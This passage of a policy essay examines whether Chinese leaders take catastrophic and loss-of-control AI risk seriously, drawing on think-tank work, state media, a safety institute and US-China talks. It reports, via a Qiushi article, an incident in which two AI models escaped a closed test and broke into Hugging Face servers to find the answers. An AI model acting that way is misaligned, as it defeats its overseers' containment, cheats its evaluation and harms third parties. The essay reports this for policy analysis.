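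Singer sees the diplomacy differently. In his 2025 article on the companies' pledge, he noted that Xi announced his initiative two weeks before China signed the Bletchley declaration. He thinks Beijing often launches a domestic version of an international idea, in the Party's own language, before joining the international one, because a policy with visibly Chinese roots lasts longer at home. On this view, the grand plans make foreign ideas acceptable in China. The Seoul commitments and the December 2024 pledge would be another example.

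A government can have a sincere concern and other motives too. The British government also wanted prestige from the Bletchley summit, and few people conclude that it had no worries about AI. Wong and Fedasiuk's main argument, about American influence and market share, would hold even if every official in Beijing feared rogue AI. Their evidence is a good reason to discount what China tells foreigners, but a much weaker reason to discount what the Party tells its own officials.

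### A powerful technology that the Party can switch off

Perhaps China's leaders don't fear losing control of AI because they don't think it could happen to them. Lily Kuo reported in The New York Times in September 2026 that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by pulling the plug, shutting down the internet and rounding up those responsible (reprinted in The Straits Times as *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls*, 2026). Many Chinese people find it almost unthinkable that the Party could lose control of a technology. It brought the internet under control, and during the pandemic it locked down cities and tracked hundreds of millions of people. Afra Wang, a journalist Kuo interviewed, asked how anyone could persuade a Party with such physical power to fear something inside a computer, according to a Ukrainian summary, ZN.ua's *Чому Китай скептично ставиться до попереджень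 про ризик втрати контролю над ШІ*.

Cutting the power would not always work, because Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, the files that anyone needs to run them. A power cut in Shanghai would not stop a copy in São Paulo. But if China's leaders believe they could switch AI off, that belief would explain much of why this concern might not shape their priorities. Officials can also prepare for a danger they expect to control. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes Chinese policymakers as largely seeing AI as powerful but governable, while The Straits Times' report under the same title (2026) describes them as preparing for some of the risks that worry American researchers.

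In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, Yaqiu Wang argues that the debate is quiet because of "control, not consent" (Wang, 2026). If she is right, the public's silence is poor evidence of how worried people are.

A related dispute is whether anyone in power expects AGI, or "superintelligence", a still more capable AI that would outdo people at everything. Sheehan, who thinks China's leaders have not assumed that AGI is close, told Thompson that Xi expects AI to help a huge number of industries. In an essay Thompson cites, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab writes that Chinese researchers who do expect AGI tend to picture it arriving slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world, while Americans are more likely to picture software that rapidly improves itself. She connects each vision to the country's resources, which in China's case means factories but too few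 chips.

Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, who calls himself an outlier, told Thompson that Chinese developers take both AGI and self-improving AI more seriously than most people believe. DeepSeek and Moonshot both name AGI as their goal. He thinks these companies see themselves as fast followers and expect to borrow whatever methods the Americans develop for controlling such systems. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. Zhipu, for one, wants its next model to be "fully self-training." If Chorzempa is right, these companies could build dangerous systems before their government expects it, having left the safety research to others.

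Some in the industry think China is too far behind to worry yet. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk American companies were debating, and said developers might need to speed up.

### Waste and jobs

Chinese officials and scholars often worry about AI for reasons other than catastrophic risk. Fu (2025), in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*, collected their doubts for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group. Economists warned that provinces were duplicating one another's AI projects and would end up with overcapacity and bad debts. The CAC's chief engineer, Sun Weimin, said that large models were overhyped and still some way from being real tools of production. In July 2025 Xi asked a conference whether every province needed to develop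 AI, computing power and electric cars. Fu also includes Yao's warning of "existential risks", but near the end, alongside data breaches and deepfake scams. Officials who think the models barely work are unlikely to worry much about them escaping human control.

Sheehan has found a similar order of concern. In early 2024 and again in early 2026, he asked about a dozen influential people in Chinese AI policy to rank seven risks over the coming decade. Jobs rose from sixth place to second, almost level with misinformation, and those two finished far ahead of the other five, which included catastrophic risk. Sheehan calls the exercise very unscientific, and he ran it before the alarm over Mythos. But the people he asked inform regulation and company policy, so a scientist's warning would have to pass through them.

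Sheehan traces much of the change to Wuhan, where the internet company Baidu was rolling out driverless taxis. In June 2024 a local taxi company complained in a public letter that technology companies were "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers. The complaint spread online, and more widely after a robotaxi hit a pedestrian. Several people in Chinese AI policy separately told him that the episode had made officials take job losses seriously. By August 2025 the AI+ plan called for assessments of the risk to employment, and within months a national standard explained how to carry them out, though companies don't yet have to.

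This supports the skeptics' view of what the Party-state prioritizes most today, but it also shows how quickly those priorities can change once a problem becomes visible in China. No comparable incident involving a model that escaped control had happened there.

Kyle Chan, who writes about Chinese industrial policy, thinks China's response to large-scale AI risk could follow the same path as its response to climate change. In *How China became climate-pilled* (2026), he recalls that China helped found the UN's climate science panel in 1988 but for years resisted binding limits on its emissions. Its leaders said rich countries had caused the problem and should pay more to fix it. Some Chinese commentators called climate change a Western plot to hold the country back, much as some now describe American warnings about AI.

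Then twelve government agencies spent four years studying what climate change would do to China itself. In 2006 they reported that worsening droughts and other effects already threatened the country's food supply. By 2011 clean technology was at the center of the five-year plan, and the talk of a plot had stopped, possibly in part because of censorship. Chan concludes that for Chinese leaders to take large-scale AI risks seriously, they must see those risks as a threat to China rather than as a foreign demand, but they need not expect superintelligence.

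Chan's comparison answers the claim that Beijing could never come to care about these risks, but it does not show that Beijing already does. Chan writes that until recently Chinese policymakers gave them less attention than deepfakes and labels for AI content. The comparison is also generous, because acting on the climate gave China a vast export industry and less dependence on imported oil, while restraint on frontier AI has no such reward, at least while China is behind. Chinese leaders also accepted the danger of climate change well before they accepted that it should limit what they did. In 2007, a year after the assessment came out, President Hu Jintao was still telling other governments that development came first for poorer countries.

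## What has China done since, and which side does it support?

In 2024 Sheehan named two signs that would show whether Beijing meant to act: a Chinese institution for frontier AI safety, and safety evaluations written into regulation. The institution appeared within six months, but the evaluations have taken longer.

### A safety institute that does not test models

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) opened in February 2025, on the sidelines of an international AI summit in Paris. Its founders presented it as China's version of an AI safety institute. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) examines the association, drawing on dozens of interviews. Its Chinese name (中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络) describes it better than the English one, because it calls the association a research network and puts "development" before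 "safety." Existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Lab, formed the association without creating a new agency. Their experts kept their old roles, and the association's listed address and phone number are at Tsinghua.

Its leading figures are Yao; Xue Lan, who also advises China's cabinet; and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. They have claimed the government's support, and Singer and colleagues find this credible, but the exact relationship is unclear.

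Unlike the American and British institutes, CnAISDA did no testing of its own as of June 2025, and it placed no requirements on Chinese developers. Its main job was to represent China abroad. Some of its members test models separately, both for answers that the government thinks damage the national image and for advice on making dangerous chemicals. The quality of that work is sometimes hard to judge. The most unexpected member is a center for industrial development under MIIT, which had played little part in international AI policy. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to argue for development among members focused on safety.

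Canada, France and India also built their institutes as networks, so that structure doesn't by itself suggest half-heartedness. CnAISDA also concentrates on catastrophic risks, which many of the newer institutes do not. So the scientists Sheehan wrote about did get a platform outside the United Nations, even though Beijing usually prefers to discuss such issues at the UN. But Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mainly to take part in global discussions. The skeptics would have predicted roughly this kind of institute, with a diplomat among its leaders and no power over any Chinese company.

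### Catastrophic risk enters the guidance

The second sign depends on the regulators. In September 2025 TC260, the CAC's standards committee, and China's computer emergency response center released version 2.0 of the risk framework that TC260 had first issued just after Sheehan's essay. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found that the new version covers catastrophic risks much more fully. The drafters warn that extremists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and they tell developers to exclude sensitive material on these subjects from training data. The first principle in their appendix on trustworthy AI is that humans should keep the final decision at critical stages. For "extreme situations" they propose circuit breakers and "one-click control," which assumes that people will still be able to shut the system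 off.

They also discuss the danger of models whose weights anyone can download, which no authoritative Chinese document had done before. A flaw in such a model can spread to everything that others build on it, and criminals can retrain it for their own purposes. The subject is sensitive in China because its companies publish so many of their models. The drafters recommend only a more thorough assessment of these flaws, which Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying.

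Wong and Fedasiuk's argument about diplomacy explains the framework less well than it explains CnAISDA. The drafters published an official English translation and mentioned Xi's global initiative, but the CAC launched the framework at its annual cybersecurity week, a domestic event. At the United Nations a week later, China promoted a different plan, about spreading AI through the economy. People from government technical bodies, universities and companies including Alibaba and Huawei wrote the framework, mainly for Chinese ministries, standards committees and developers. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in a Chinese-language explainer that the new version had brought existential risks into policy considerations. Officials had dropped long-term risks from a draft standard in May 2024, so including them in the framework was a change, which supports Sheehan's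 argument.

But the framework is not binding. The first version led to a plan for technical standards within four months, and the finished standards from that plan that Sheehan and Singer mention cover labels on AI-generated content. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, TC260 invited organizations to help write a formal standard for grading AI risks. The drafters also recommend "establishing an AI safety assessment system," but that is not yet the regulation Sheehan told readers to look for. He and Singer concluded that control of politically sensitive content had driven China's binding rules up to then, and that this was unlikely to change.

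By July 2026, Sheehan was describing a constantly evolving system of mandatory registration and testing for models, with labels for AI-generated content, strict rules for companion chatbots and "emerging safeguards on agentic AI," or AI that carries out tasks on its own. The safeguards on agents come closest to frontier safety, because an agent can do damage without anyone reading its output. The other measures fit the skeptics' account of a state that first regulates what people see and hear. Loss of control was still in the CAC's latest framework that September, as Lee conceded, but the framework is only guidance and does not require companies to test for it.

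### Xi's speech and the Party's journal

Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. He said AI should be "safe, reliable and controllable," and compared it to a *qianlima*, a legendary horse, that should run both fast and steady. He had used that phrase about safety in 2018, and Sheehan had not counted it as frontier AI safety. But Xi also included a call for greater awareness of risk among his four main points, and he asked how humans should live with machines once machines begin to think.

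*Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, explained the line two days later on its website. In *Let AI, This Thousand-Li Horse, Run Both Fast and Steady*, its commentator (2026) began with speed, which was to come from home-grown technology, industry and new uses, but wrote that AI needs both speed and stability to avoid stagnation and recklessness. The risks named were biased algorithms, information bubbles, misuse of data and a wider gap between rich and poor countries. The concrete promises were 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries and a weather-warning system for thirty nations. None of this requires a belief in catastrophic risk, so the speech, at least as the journal's website presented it, favors the skeptics.

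On 24 July the same website published a quite different article, Zhong Yan's *Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?* (2026), which opened by saying that what humanity had long feared had finally happened. OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had escaped from a closed cybersecurity test. They got onto the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, apparently because they inferred that it held material about the test. Zhong compared them to an exam candidate who climbs out of the room and searches the teacher's drawers for the answers.

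Zhong then gave Chinese readers the standard Western argument for why this is dangerous. An AI needs no malice to do harm. If it pursues one goal hard enough and has enough tools, it will remove whatever is in the way, like the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary machine that turns the Earth into paper clips. Checking each thing the AI writes isn't enough, because hundreds of small steps that seem harmless can add up to harm. Zhong quoted Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI escapes control completely. Zhong also included the view of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, that such fears project human behavior onto machines, but sided with those who think the risk is real.

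Zhong's remedy was more familiar. Zhong wrote that refusing to develop AI was by no means the answer, and that Europe regulated too strictly while the United States cared too little about safety, as the OpenAI incident had shown. An American accident is easy for a Party website to publicize, but a writer who only wanted to embarrass Washington did not need to mention paper clips. Zhong's explanation of the danger is also the opposite of treating *anquan* as censorship.

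The print journal went further in November. In *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026), Qing Yuan listed dangers that cross borders, including faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on city water and power systems, and military algorithms that could escalate a conflict by mistake. Qing found it "even more alarming" that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect. It might even create "major safety/security risks that threaten human survival" (威胁人类生存的重大安全风险). The word *anquan* often leaves unclear whether safety or security is meant, but here the context makes clear that the danger is AI escaping human control.

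Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs, who also noted that some Chinese readers understand the key phrase as a looser "intelligence burst." The looser translation makes little difference, because the same sentence also mentions goals that diverge from human ones and the threat to survival. The passage doesn't look like an editor's slip, since *Qiushi*'s website ran all of it again in a shorter article on 27 November.

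The other view is that the journal is expressing only its own opinion and that no policy has changed. The rest of Qing's article supports that view. It also criticizes American export controls and the exclusion of poorer countries, and its warning that AI might end humanity takes up one sentence. The remedies, which the website republished separately, include red lines that nobody may cross, early warning and emergency response, alongside room for industry to experiment. Qing argues that because rival governments don't trust each other, they should first cooperate on less sensitive matters such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. The article doesn't ask anyone to slow down. Proposing such a modest start in response to a threat to humanity suggests that Qing either is very patient about diplomacy or has no mandate to propose more.

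Still, this is better evidence for Sheehan than anything in the commentaries on the Third Plenum decision, which could discuss AI safety at length without naming a catastrophe. The Party publishes *Qiushi* to tell its members how to think. Publication there doesn't make an idea policy, but it makes it respectable for an official to repeat. Wen Ping's *Let Technology Always Be a Human Tool* (2026) had already taken up the broader theme of human control in the journal's mid-July issue, two days before Xi spoke.

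### The reaction to pacing

China can talk about human survival without giving up much. Taking part in pacing would require it to give up a great deal, so the reaction to pacing was a harder test.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September 2026. Within days a foreign ministry spokesperson called it "fearmongering" and the *Global Times*, a nationalist state newspaper, called it a "Cold War script." Sheehan and Zhuang point out that Amodei had also argued that America could slow down only as far as its lead over the Chinese Communist Party allowed. To protect that lead, he wanted tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on Chinese companies that train their models on the output of American models. Sheehan and Zhuang think the Party will always respond to an attack on itself before a technical proposal, so these reactions don't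 show that Beijing considered a slowdown and refused.

The timing supports them. In June and July, Sam Altman of OpenAI, executives at Anthropic and more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies said that safety might require a slowdown. Mainstream Chinese media gave this some coverage, and no official attacked it. The anger came only when someone tied the idea to a plan for holding China back. However, no official had welcomed the idea in the summer either.

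In the state-run *Global Times*, Chen (2026) argued in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* that crowning a winner clearly would not make the shared risks of AI any less real. Two days later, Qi (2026) reported in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* that Chinese experts believed Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate wanted to contain China. A reader could conclude from the two articles that AI is dangerous and that Americans can't be trusted on the subject. That message is compatible with Sheehan's essay, but a government that cared only about the chips would also publish it.

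The idea of slowing AI development could be aired in China before Amodei took it up in the United States. On 9 January the *People's Daily* (2026) published an interview with Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who also runs an AI safety institute in Beijing. Zeng spoke for himself, but the paper, which belongs to the Communist Party's Central Committee, chose to publish his views. He said it was better to slow down slightly and lay solid foundations for safety than to rush and lead humanity into irreversible danger. He doubted that the usual way of training models on human feedback would work on a superintelligence, and he wanted an international body with real enforcement powers. *China Daily* published an English version in February, headlined *Superintelligence development: Better slow than sorry* (2026).

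Sheehan and Zhuang found that many people outside the government, in Chinese technology and policy circles, doubted Amodei's motives, while others doubted that a slowdown could work. Both objections are consistent with the danger being real. In conversation, some influential members of the policy community said they were increasingly worried about frontier risks and interested in pacing as one response. These remarks are weaker evidence than a signed statement because readers can't check who made them or whether anyone listens to those people.

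Prominent advisers' public remarks since then are less encouraging. On 2 December, at a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen said that "development is paramount" and that nobody should restrict it "simply because of one concern or another." *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) relays the remarks from the *South China Morning Post*. Gao co-wrote the 2021 warning about AGI, once lectured the Politburo, and now sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy.

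Gao has not fully changed his mind. He would still restrict systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives, which is close to what worried him in 2021. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, objected to company chiefs deciding how fast the field moves. He suggested treating AI like civil aviation, which combines strict safety requirements with plenty of innovation. Xue Lan, who moderated, sounded more worried, according to Faisal. He warned that companies might not know in advance when a model would cross the limits they had set for it. The panel spent much of its time on AI that builds its own successors, and agreed that the industry was already having to deal with it.

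So someone can hold the belief Sheehan documented and still oppose a slowdown. On the narrower question of what Beijing prioritizes, Gao's answer supports the skeptics, and he is the kind of scientist Sheehan's argument relied on.

### Talks with Washington

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, and their governments then agreed to hold an official dialogue on AI. When Xi visited Washington in September, the White House announced that the two sides would meet again by November and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. It called both "Super Intelligence" measures, using the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Lee reports that neither government agreed to slow anything down. Trump had written beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. Xi repeated that AI must stay under human control.

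China's refusal to slow down is poor evidence about China in particular, since the American president also refused. An incident channel is useful if a model escapes or an automated attack looks like a deliberate one. Neither side has to give up any capability to set one up, so even a government that is only mildly concerned would accept it.

In November the two leaders met again at a summit in Shenzhen. The next day Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails," and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. According to jacquesthibs, China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail. If the Chinese government was using AI safety to look responsible, as Wong and Fedasiuk argue, it passed up a good opportunity to do so in that record. But a leadership anxious to restrain frontier AI would presumably also have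 wanted the guardrails in writing.

Sheehan proposes "AI safety in parallel," in which each government acts for its own reasons and the two exchange information about tests. It is an attempt to get something useful from talks like these without settling what Beijing believes. One of his aims is to calm the race. If neither side knows what the other is doing about safety, he argues, leaders in both countries will assume the other has dropped all caution in order to win, and will be tempted to do the same. He also thinks Americans could learn from how China registers and tests models, though not from its controls on speech. He admits that all this may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

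The plan requires less of Beijing than pacing does, and it could work even if the skeptics are right that China puts development first. But it would fail if they are right that safety talks are mainly diplomacy, because diplomats cannot compare methods for catching a model that evades its operator. China sent mostly foreign-policy officials to Geneva in 2024. If it sends engineers to the new dialogue, that will be better evidence for Sheehan's view than another statement about human control.
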